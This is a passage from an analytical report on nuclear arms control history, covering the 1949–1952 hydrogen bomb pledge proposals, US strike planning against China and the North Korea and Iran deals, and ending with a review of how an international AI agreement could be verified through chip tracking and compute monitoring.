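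The argument fits nuclear technology less well. The researchers argue that states accept reactor inspections because inspectors learn little from them about tanks, aircraft or army bases. West German officials in 1967 worried about industrial espionage, but not about wider military secrets. Yet the ratings for nuclear technology stay the same from 1945 to 2020, so they cannot alone explain why the Soviet Union refused inspections in 1946 and many states later accepted them. Who the inspectors were, and what their government could do with the information, mattered as much as the technology.

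The ratings also depend on the researchers' judgement of which features matter most, and the most favourable group contains only two cases. The table is more useful for identifying the problems negotiators will face than for predicting whether they will succeed.

### When adversaries do agree

A technology's properties change slowly, so they cannot explain why two governments that have refused each other's terms for years suddenly sign an agreement. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman looks for the reason in domestic politics. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

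Vaynman argues that agreements become more likely when a government becomes less sure of its adversary's intentions. A government that is 90 per cent sure its rival will cheat has little reason to negotiate. If a new leader or a political crisis lowers that estimate to about 50 per cent, an agreement may be worth the risk, but only with intrusive monitoring in case the rival does cheat. She calls this risking. Governments that already trust each other may instead respond to greater uncertainty by replacing an informal understanding with a written agreement and light reporting, which she calls hedging.

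In September 1987, with the missile treaty nearly finished, President Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's political troubles at home. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the treaty possible. But Gorbachev was actually more willing to accept inspection than his predecessors, so it is hard to separate the effect of uncertainty from that of a better negotiating partner.

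Her argument suggests that a leading state with an offer to make should pay attention to changes of government. The inspection problem remains, because the distrustful governments that take a risk on an agreement also insist on close monitoring.

### The hydrogen bomb: 1949

Two months after the first Soviet atomic test, American scientists were debating the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", a much larger weapon that uses a fission bomb to ignite heavy forms of hydrogen. Designers can make it more powerful by adding fuel. On 30 October 1949 the General Advisory Committee (1949), which advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, opposed an all-out effort to build one. The committee thought such an effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

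Six of the eight members present, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate statement. They wanted the president to tell the world that starting to develop the weapon was wrong, and to invite other nations to join a "solemn pledge" not to develop or build such weapons.

They thought the pledge could work "even without control machinery", because existing instruments would very probably detect a test by another power and the United States could respond to a violation with its stock of atomic bombs. The whole committee agreed that only an actual explosion could show whether a design worked and that a country might need many tests, which made tests worth watching for. It also knew of no civilian use for the weapon, so a government could not easily disguise a test as something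 peaceful.

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, developed the idea in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He imagined a ban on any thermonuclear explosion large enough to release material into the international atmosphere. Verifying it would have required no entry to Soviet territory, only the methods that had revealed the Soviet atomic test in September 1949. Both countries could have continued their theoretical work.

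In the same report, the committee strongly supported "boosters", fission bombs that use a little hydrogen fuel to increase their power, and expected tests of them in 1951. It also wanted reactors that could make tritium, a form of hydrogen needed for boosters and probably for the Super. Under a pledge limited to the Super, a country could therefore have gone beyond theory, gaining experience with hydrogen fuel and storing tritium, without breaking its word.

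President Truman never had to consider the pledge. He appointed three officials to advise him, but they met only twice before reporting, and their staff did not study the pledge. Fermi and Rabi did not campaign for it, partly because the whole debate was secret. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that American restraint would not stop anyone else from building the weapon. This argument addressed the position of the committee's majority, but not a proposal for both countries to stop. At a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950, Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build the weapon, heard that they could, and decided to go ahead.

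### The hydrogen bomb: 1952

Bush revived the idea early in 1952, before anyone had exploded a thermonuclear device. He served with Oppenheimer and Allen Dulles of the CIA on a five-member panel advising the State Department on disarmament. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record its meeting with senior officials on 6 May. The panel advised postponing the first American test so that Washington could seek an agreement with Moscow that neither country would test such a device. Like Fermi and Rabi, its members relied on detecting tests from outside the country.

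The device due for testing on 1 November weighed about 80 tons, too heavy for an aircraft to carry. Officials expected to start adding usable weapons to the stockpile eighteen months after a successful test. Delaying the test would therefore not have affected American forces immediately, though it would have postponed those weapons. Bush took his case as far as Acheson, by then Secretary of State, who thought it was too late to change the plan. Nobody asked Truman to delay the test for this purpose, and it went ahead on schedule.

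The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear bomb nine months later, in August 1953. It first tested one using the more powerful two-stage American principle in November 1955. The American lead was nine months or three years, depending on which test one counts, and neither government could have known that in 1952.

Herbert York, a physicist and weapons designer, later argued that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet test and still caught up, protected by its much larger stock of atomic bombs. Bundy found the technical argument convincing, but thought no president could have survived the political damage if the Soviets had appeared to build the weapon first. He thought Truman had chosen correctly between the two options he was given, but objected that nobody had offered Truman a third.

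In *Crossing the Rubicon* (1989), the historian Barton Bernstein asked whether the 1952 proposal was a missed opportunity to stop the hydrogen bomb. The chief doubt is whether Stalin would have agreed. A test ban would have spared him the foreign inspectors he objected to in 1946, but he would have had to give up a new weapon while the Americans kept many more atomic bombs than he had. Bundy found no sign that the Soviet government hesitated before deciding to build the hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, one of its designers, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. He was well placed to judge, but his remark applies better to one-sided restraint than to an agreement whose violations could be detected.

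A short delay would also have changed who made the decision. Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, and Stalin died in March. By Vaynman's reasoning, new leaders on both sides should have improved the chances of an agreement. But when Stalin died, Soviet designers were only five months from their own test, so his successors would have had to stop them almost at once.

The episode is hard to explain with Coe and Vaynman's model. They expect states to make a deal without inspectors whenever each can watch the other well enough from outside to deter cheating. If Fermi and Rabi were right about detection and retaliation, that condition held in 1949, yet neither government raised the subject with the other. Perhaps officials would not have trusted the detectors with so much at stake. Coe and Vaynman also assume that governments consider every available agreement, but Truman's advisers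 never presented this one to him.

### Multiple warheads: the offers of 1970

A missile with multiple independently targetable warheads can hit several places at once. The United States first flight-tested such missiles in August 1968, and the Soviet Union followed about five years later, in 1973. In the spring of 1970, during the SALT negotiations in Vienna, each side proposed banning them.

| | American offer | Soviet offer |
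|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| Inspectors on national territory | Required | None |

The American terms would have preserved the American advantage. The United States had been testing for more than eighteen months and could have kept a proven design, and even warheads, in storage, while Soviet engineers could not have tested a design of their own. Moscow also refused to admit inspectors. Washington in turn refused the Soviet terms, under which Soviet engineers could have caught up by testing and the United States had no way to check a ban on production without entering Soviet factories.

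The United States began deploying the missiles that June, during the talks. In 1972, SALT I limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and the Soviet Union deployed its own multiple warheads in the mid-1970s.

Washington may not have expected Moscow to accept its terms. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman note that it sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, knowing that Moscow would refuse and look unreasonable. That would explain the demand for inspectors in 1970, but the United States also had a real need for them. Satellites could count launchers but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone.

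Each country could watch many of the other's flight tests from outside, using radar and other instruments. A ban on testing alone would therefore have needed few inspectors if the two sides had agreed on it before August 1968, because neither would have had a proven design. By 1970 the United States had one, and the Soviet Union would have had to trust it not to install warheads that nobody could count. Bundy likewise argued that a test ban could keep the hydrogen bomb from appearing only if the ban took effect before the first test.

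### What outsiders can check without entering

Several of these agreements and proposals relied on evidence that a state could collect without the other's permission to enter.

| What the terms limit | How outsiders can check | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Large warships | Spies, newspapers and ships under construction | Small excesses in tonnage |
| Missile silos and submarines | Satellites | Stored missiles and the number of warheads on each one |
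| Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere | Analysis of debris in the air | Design work, stored material and parts that nobody has tested |
| Missile flight tests | Radar and other distant sensors | Production, storage and use of a design already tested |

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, without inspectors. They left out underground tests because distant instruments could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, and the three governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The treaty shows that Moscow would accept a test ban that did not require opening its territory, though by then the Soviet Union and the United States both had hydrogen bombs and neither had to give them up.

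Outside detection works best when a state has to do something conspicuous before it can rely on a weapon. It usually comes late, because by the time instruments detect a test, the state that ran it may already have the materials and people for more. The watching state's response then depends on what weapons it still has.

Verification from outside a country works poorly where military and civilian activity look alike. In 1967 an American official observed that intelligence could often find another country's nuclear plants but usually could not determine what went on inside them. Satellites can photograph a reactor but cannot show where its plutonium goes. In 1946, a test ban would have been the easiest limit on fission weapons to check from outside, but the United States had already tested and used its bombs. The ban would have kept the Soviet Union from proving that its first bomb worked,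 while the United States would have given up only the chance to improve a weapon it already had.

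## Offers, deadlines and strikes aimed at later nuclear programmes

The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. Most other countries had not started to build them, so a nuclear power could now offer many states inspection and control before they acquired such weapons.

### The standing offer of 1968

In July 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature. A state that joins without nuclear weapons promises not to make or acquire any, and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that it is not diverting nuclear material from civilian use. In return it keeps the right to develop nuclear power, and other members promise to help it do so. Members that have nuclear weapons also promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

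The treaty let nations run their own enrichment plants and reactors, which Barnard and colleagues had thought too dangerous in 1946. A member can therefore lawfully come close to building a bomb, and it can leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. At first, inspectors concentrated on the plants that governments declared. After they learned how much Iraq had hidden before 1991, the IAEA drew up an additional protocol that lets them visit other places, but it binds only the countries that accept it.

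About 190 states belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan built bombs without ever joining, and North Korea left. That is a good record, but many members either never wanted a bomb or relied on a nuclear-armed ally, so it is hard to say how many states the treaty itself stopped from building one.

Fear of China helped produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Dean Rusk, the American Secretary of State, said in December 1963 that his country's interest in such an agreement was "95%" because of Communist China (Burr, 2014, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*). But the treaty counts any country that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state. China had done so in 1964, so it could keep its weapons when it eventually joined.

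### China, 1963 and 1964

Mao Zedong authorised a full-scale nuclear programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. In 1956 he told colleagues that China had to have the bomb "if we don't want to be bullied". Soviet engineers helped at first, but the aid agreement began to collapse in 1959.

By January 1963 President Kennedy thought the United States should be "prepared to take some form of action unless [the Chinese] agreed to desist" (Burr and Richelson, 2001, *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*). The statement had the form of an ultimatum, but Kennedy made it to his advisers, who raised the matter with Moscow and Taiwan instead of Beijing.

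The Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how to persuade or force China to sign a nuclear test ban. In April 1963 they replied with options ranging from trade and food aid to a blockade and a nuclear attack on a selected target. General Curtis LeMay, who signed the covering note, thought overt force was unrealistic because China might not keep to a treaty it signed under duress. He believed Soviet cooperation could determine whether air strikes led to escalation or made China quickly give in on the test ban.

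American officials therefore tried to recruit the Soviet Union. In May Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, suggested to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that they talk privately. Dobrynin instead complained about a planned NATO missile force that would involve West Germany. In June William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, told a White House meeting that with Soviet help "the Chinese could be handled even if it required an accidental drop", presumably of bombs. In July Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether he would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev refused to discuss it, and said that China would become "more restrained" once it had the bomb. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a joint strike in mind or only wanted to explore the subject.

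The plans for acting without Moscow were unpromising. When a visiting general from Taiwan suggested a commando raid, Kennedy asked whether the Chinese would shoot down the aircraft carrying 300 to 500 men so far inland. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing, but it required so many flights that they proposed studying the use of nuclear weapons as well.

Robert Johnson of the State Department's planning staff then examined the whole idea in *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action* (1964). He estimated that an attack would put the Chinese plants out of operation for four to five years at best. The United States would then have to decide whether to attack again in worse conditions. It could not be sure it knew where all the plants were. A general warning issued in advance would lead China to strengthen its air defences and help it justify the programme.

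Johnson also considered whether arms control could supply a legal case for force. The United States would negotiate agreements against spreading nuclear weapons and producing material for them, and then enforce them on China. He thought this would fail at almost every step. France was unlikely to join, and the Soviet Union would probably not accept an agreement without France. The American proposals contained no penalties, and an agreement on economic sanctions would create a presumption against military ones. China would probably have tested a bomb and become an accepted nuclear power, like France, before the negotiations ended. A leading state that hopes to use a rival's refusal to justify an attack needs other governments to agree beforehand that it would, and American planners did not expect them to.

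Johnson's more basic objection was that a Chinese bomb would not matter enough, because the United States could devastate China without suffering the same in return. In Bas and Coe's terms, the expected shift in power was smaller than the cost of preventing it.

Johnson was right to worry about missing targets. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, and they thought the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was unfinished. According to Burr and Richelson, the plant had produced its first satisfactory bomb-grade uranium by mid-January 1964. In April a complex at Jiuquan made the first nuclear parts for the bomb. Johnson's list of known production sites included Lanzhou and Baotou but not Jiuquan, so an attack on those two sites that summer would probably have left the material for the first test untouched.

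On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' view that it was better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". The administration approached Moscow once more, and on 25 September Dobrynin told Bundy that Chinese bombs were of no importance against the Soviet Union or the United States. China exploded its first device on 16 October. The day before, CIA scientists had written that a test could come at any time, though they expected it within six to eight months.

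Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good, since China did not use its bomb to threaten its neighbours as Kennedy had feared. George Rathjens, an official at the disarmament agency, argued at the time that Robert Johnson had given too little weight to the bomb's effect on other countries. India tested its own device ten years later, which supports his argument.

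### North Korea, 1994

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under a full agreement until 1992. The inspectors' measurements suggested that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to see two waste sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty, but suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. In May 1994 it began unloading fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel contained enough plutonium for about five bombs, and American intelligence thought North Korea might already have enough for one or two.

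The United States prepared sanctions and reinforcements, and the Pentagon drew up a plan to bomb Yongbyon. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. Its artillery could reach Seoul, and American commanders expected a war to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties. Former President Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June and returned with the outline of a deal.

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor, its plutonium plant and two larger reactors under construction, and the IAEA monitored the freeze. In return, the United States would arrange for North Korea to receive two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003. It would also arrange for 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until those reactors were running. Both countries would move towards normal relations.

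The order of the steps raised a problem similar to the one disputed in 1946. North Korea had to account for the plutonium it had already made only after a significant part of the reactor project was complete, but before the key nuclear parts arrived. Inspectors could therefore confirm the freeze for years without learning whether the country already had a bomb. Washington accepted this because the material North Korea might make in future mattered more than the small amount it might have hidden.

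Both sides then moved slowly. Oil shipments often came late, and builders did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. North Korea meanwhile sought equipment to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb that the monitors at Yongbyon could not observe. When American officials confronted it about this in October 2002, the agreement collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

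The agreement stopped North Korea's plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years without a war. That is twice the delay Robert Johnson estimated, at the low end, for an air strike on China. The agreement also prevented the running of two larger reactors that could have yielded enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. Critics still call it a failure because North Korea cheated and got the bomb.

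### Iran, 2015

Iran's enrichment programme was much further advanced when Iran reached its agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China in July 2015. American officials estimated that Iran could make enough bomb-grade uranium for one weapon in two or three months. Years of sanctions had sharply reduced its oil exports, and Israel and the United States had spoken of using force. The talks made little progress until the United States stopped insisting on no enrichment at all and accepted a small programme under close inspection.

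The main limits were these:

- Iran could run 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, for ten years.
- It could enrich only to 3.67 per cent uranium-235, a level for power stations, for fifteen years.
- It could keep no more than 300 kilograms of this uranium, weighed as a chemical compound, over the same period.
- Inspectors could monitor its centrifuge workshops for twenty years and its uranium mills for twenty-five.

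Governments used these limits to lengthen the time Iran would need to make the material for one bomb to about a year. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Turning natural uranium into enough 90 per cent uranium for a bomb takes around 5,000 units, and each of the old centrifuges does about 0.9 a year. The permitted machines could together do roughly 4,550 units a year, so they would need about thirteen months, or perhaps eleven if they started from the permitted stock. Building a usable weapon would take more time, which would add to the warning.

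Tracking uranium from the mill onwards revived part of the American plan of 1946, but left the plants under national control. A secret enrichment plant would also have needed secret supplies of ore and centrifuges.

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the agreement and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Trump objected that the limits would expire and did not cover missiles. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, cut back monitoring, and in 2021 started enriching uranium to 60 per cent. The agreement had worked while both sides kept to it, but it could not stop the United States, the stronger side, from leaving.

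### The deadline and strikes of 2025

In March 2025 Trump wrote to Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, proposing talks and giving Iran about two months to reach a deal. The talks began in Oman on 12 April. By then Iran needed perhaps a week to make enough material for one bomb. The United States later demanded an end to all enrichment, while Iran offered to limit enrichment but insisted on continuing it.

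On 12 June the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its inspection duties, and Iran announced another enrichment plant. Israel attacked the next day. Trump pointed out that he had given Iran 60 days to make a deal and that this was day 61. Another round of talks had been due that Sunday. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting ended two days later.

This came closer than any earlier case to the ultimatum Russell wanted, but Iran did not consent. Trump had the means and the will to carry out the threat, and inspectors could have checked a ban on enrichment. The weak point was the promise that Iran would be safe if it complied. Iranian leaders had seen the United States leave one agreement while they were keeping it, and an attack two days before a planned meeting gave them more reason to doubt the next promise. Iran might have refused any president, since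 it had defended its right to enrich for twenty years.

The four cases differ in what the target could gain by agreeing:

| | How close the programme was | What the target was offered | Threat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | Its first test came in October 1964 | Nothing, beyond a place in the test ban | A strike that Washington discussed but did not announce | A bomb, and no war |
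| North Korea, 1994 | It may have had plutonium for one or two bombs | Two reactors, oil and better relations | Sanctions, with a strike plan in reserve | An eight-year freeze, then a bomb in 2006 |
| Iran, 2015 | Two or three months from material for one bomb | Limited enrichment and relief from sanctions | More sanctions, and possibly force | Iran kept the main limits until after the United States left |
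| Iran, 2025 | About a week from material for one bomb | Relief from sanctions, but no enrichment | Attack after about sixty days | Badly damaged plants and an unverified uranium stock |

Bas and Coe expected deals either early in a programme or near its end. The deals with North Korea and, in 2015, with Iran fit the late kind, and both had fairly generous terms. Under the 2025 deadline, which came even later in its programme, Iran was offered less on enrichment than it had received in 2015.

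### What inspectors can see in late 2026

Iran had recently declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan, and its first inspection was due on the day the strikes of June 2025 began. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants and ended inspectors' access to the bombed sites, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA still does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

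The IAEA's best estimate is that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, the day of the first attack, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Nobody outside Iran can say how much there is now or where it is. Inspectors should normally check such material every month. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said that the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them.

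Enriching uranium from 60 to 90 per cent takes less than 2 per cent of the 5,000 units of work needed when starting from natural uranium. By the same rough arithmetic as before, a hidden plant with 300 of Iran's oldest centrifuges could do this for one bomb in about three months. Destroying thousands of centrifuges therefore gains less time than it appears to if the stock of 60 per cent uranium survives.

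The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing Khamenei and other senior officials. Nuclear sites were hit in the war that followed, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. A memorandum ended the war in June. The draft required Iran at a minimum to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to officials cited in Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran's nuclear program* (2026) explained that the two governments left the rest of the nuclear programme to two months of further talks.

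Those talks have not produced an agreement. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that on 12 November Trump said the United States did not need one and moved Vice President JD Vance from the negotiations to domestic work. Two weeks earlier, Iran's foreign minister had said he saw no need to meet the Americans at that stage.

Inspectors still have access to the Bushehr nuclear power station, which they visited from 12 to 15 September. It runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent and is the least worrying part of the programme. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a letter in which Iran refused to discuss resuming other inspections while Trump was publicly threatening its nuclear sites. Iran also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about the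 programme, and asked the IAEA to keep the information it gathered confidential.

The agency has to rely on evidence from outside the bombed sites. In November it reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where it believes Iran stores enriched uranium. The vehicles might be moving uranium or clearing rubble, and pictures of the entrance are not enough to tell which.

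Western governments accuse Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA replied that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The attacks did not end Iran's treaty obligations, but its fear that inspection reports could guide further attacks is reasonable. Iraq had similar fears in the 1990s. Bas and Coe's model also suggests that the longer the United States and Israel go without news of the programme, the more advanced they will assume it to be, which is dangerous for both sides.

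### Statistical studies of threats and strikes

Two studies of nuclear threats in the same 2013 issue of the journal *International Organization* seemed to contradict each other. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined 210 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another give something up or change its behaviour. States with nuclear weapons got what they demanded about 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 32 per cent for states without them. After allowing for other differences between the cases, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that nuclear weapons helped. They argue that a nuclear attack is a poor way to take most of the things states demand, and would do the attacker too much harm for the threat to be believable.

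Matthew Kroenig, in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studied 20 crises in which states on both sides had nuclear weapons. He counted each state against each of its opponents, which gave him 52 observations. States with more warheads than their opponent achieved their basic goals 54 per cent of the time, and states with fewer did so 19 per cent of the time. He reasons that both sides run a risk of nuclear war, and that the side expecting to suffer less can bear more of that risk.

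The results are compatible because a state can win one of Kroenig's crises by defending what it already has, while Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether a state can make another give something up. Kroenig's data also leave out every crisis in which only one side had the bomb, so his finding doesn't directly apply to a monopoly. A few crises supply many of his observations. Sechser and Fuhrmann's work is the better guide to an ultimatum like Russell's, and it gives little support to the idea that the bomb would have made Stalin sign.

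*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, examines the cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Governments were more likely to do either if the two countries had recently fought, if the country with the programme was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies were far apart. Governments that felt threatened enough were willing to accept serious consequences for attacking.

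All three conditions held between the United States and China in 1963, ten years after the Korean War, and Washington considered an attack but decided against it. Because the study's results cover attacks that were seriously considered as well as those carried out, they are better evidence of what leads a president to consider a strike than of what leads him to order one.

### The states that never start

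Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of sanctions deters countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes, so the poor record of sanctions in stopping programmes is misleading. He studied countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, using a new list of American sanctions over nuclear programmes. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made such sanctions a credible threat. Countries that depended heavily on the United States for trade or protection were much less likely to start a weapons programme after that. Sanctions did little against programmes already under way.

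This is a selection effect, which arises when the cases researchers can observe differ systematically from those they cannot. Here, the states that are easiest to deter never start programmes, so they are not counted. Suppose 100 governments would like a bomb, and 80 of them depend on American trade. If the threat of sanctions deters all 80, only the other 20 start programmes. If sanctions then stop two of those, anyone counting programmes will find a success rate of 10 per cent, although the policy has stopped 82 of the 100 governments.

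South Korea and Taiwan help show the mechanism because they began their programmes before the American threat was well established. Both relied on the United States for their defence and gave way when it pressured them in the 1970s. North Korea, by contrast, had almost no trade with the United States to lose.

The same problem affects studies of military threats. A government that expects to give in may do so before anyone makes an open demand, so lists of threats contain a high share of stubborn targets. Nuclear weapons may therefore be more useful for coercion than Sechser and Fuhrmann's 20 per cent suggests. But it is also easy to imagine unrecorded successes that never happened. Miller's argument is stronger because he could compare dependent countries with others before and after the laws changed.

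His finding is a reason to make threats before a programme starts. A government can quietly decide not to start a programme, but abandoning one after years of work, with much of its prestige at stake, means retreating in public. The Soviet Union had started its programme by September 1942, nearly three years before the United States had a bomb to threaten it with.

### A rival of equal rank

Miller's result applies poorly to a rival as strong as the leading state. It relies on the target's need for American trade and protection, and in 1946 the Soviet Union could do without both. Sanctions have rarely stopped the few governments insulated from such pressure, and a great power is among them.

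Evidence from past strikes is also hard to apply to a rival of equal strength. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and neither country could do much in return. The Allies attacked facilities serving Germany's programme during the Second World War, but they were already fighting Germany and risked little extra. Iran is far weaker than the United States, yet by closing one strait it raised prices enough for Vance to blame the war for his party's losses in the November elections, and a state as strong as the United States could do much more damage.

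China in 1964 is the closest comparison. It was poor, but it was too large to occupy, able to attack Taiwan and still formally allied with Moscow. The United States had an overwhelming nuclear advantage but decided to accept a Chinese bomb.

The lessons about terms carry over better because they do not depend on the target being weak. Iran accepted limits on enrichment but refused to give it up, and the Soviet Union would probably have cared at least as much about keeping its own plants. Bombing left inspectors unable to monitor Iran's uranium, and it would do the same in a larger country with more hiding places.

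An equal might be easier to deal with in one respect, because it would have more reason to believe the leading state's promises. When the United States left the 2015 agreement, Iran could do little in response except enrich more uranium. A rival with strong forces of other kinds could punish the leading state for breaking its word.

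## Technical studies: what an agreement on AI could verify

Inspectors in Iran could count centrifuges and weigh uranium for as long as the government let them in. An agreement on AI would also have to limit things that inspectors can measure.

A modern AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Developers produce it by training, in which thousands of specialised chips process large amounts of data for weeks or months. Running the finished model to answer a question, called inference, takes far less computing power each time but uses the same kinds of chip.

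An agreement could limit how much computing power goes into training, what people use models for, or which models they may deploy. Limits on training are the easiest to express as a number. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals, four of which set such limits. The strictest would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, while the two loosest would allow a thousand times as many. Rules on use and deployment are harder to state precisely. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya suggests that governments might allow only approved models to operate and ban uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns.

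According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research organisation RAND, a verifier needs to know which models, data and code an operator ran, whatever the rule. The evidence could come from the chips, the buildings and power supplies that serve them, records of computation, or staff.

### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the American and Chinese governments could check each other's AI work if each were willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. They recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than relying on a search for secret data centres. Fewer than twenty factories make the most advanced chips, while developers are learning to spread one training run over many small sites.

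In the simplest version, owners declare their chips, inspectors count them and check their identities, and cameras watch for removals. Governments could start this within a year. A less intrusive method would have each chip answer signals from servers in known places. The delay in its reply would show roughly how far away it was. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take two to four years, mainly because each chip needs a secret key that a government holding the chip could not extract.

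Existing chips are harder to track than new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, an image classifier recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could hide a site with as many as 100,000 chips. They think finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail first.

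A hidden site matters more when the limit is low. An H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Ten thousand of them would pass a limit of 10²⁴ operations in three days and one of 10²⁵ in a month, but would need eight years to pass 10²⁷. A high limit is therefore much easier to verify, but it becomes obsolete as training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about four years.

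### Checking what known chips are doing

Training and inference both consist of basic arithmetic, so inspectors cannot tell them apart by looking at the machines. Switching the chips off would prevent both, and inspectors could confirm it by checking the power supply, but the owner would lose all legitimate use of the chips. The alternatives differ in how much access they require and how long they would take to prepare. The preparation times below come from Scher and Thiergart, except in the last two rows.

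| Mechanism | What it observes | Access needed | Readiness and preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and inspections | Number, identity and location of chips | Visits and cameras | Existing methods; under a year |
| Remote location checks | Rough position of each chip | A secure key in the chip, but no visits | Feasible, but security is unproven; two to four years |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Amount of data entering and leaving each group | Visits, cameras and control of network equipment, but no code | Mostly existing parts; under two years |
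| Power signatures | Electrical activity during permitted work | Sensors and a temporary view of the code | Laboratory tests; under two years |
| Re-running samples of work | Whether declared work gives the declared result | Full records, in a data centre both sides trust | Incomplete methods; one to five years |
| Guard processors | A chip's operations, memory or communications | Sealed hardware beside or inside the chip | Designs; one to three years beside existing chips, two to five inside new ones |
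| Network taps | Data passing between chips or out of the building | Devices on the cables, and stored records | Designs; a few months for a demonstration device |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know | Protected contact with employees | Established practice; little preparation |

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, whereas chips answering questions in text only have to send out the answers. Slow links could therefore hinder training while still allowing text answers. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. The usual way of training across groups needs about 1.5 million times as much outside traffic as text answers do. They think researchers could reduce this by a factor of 10,000, but training would still need about 150 times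 as much traffic as text answers.

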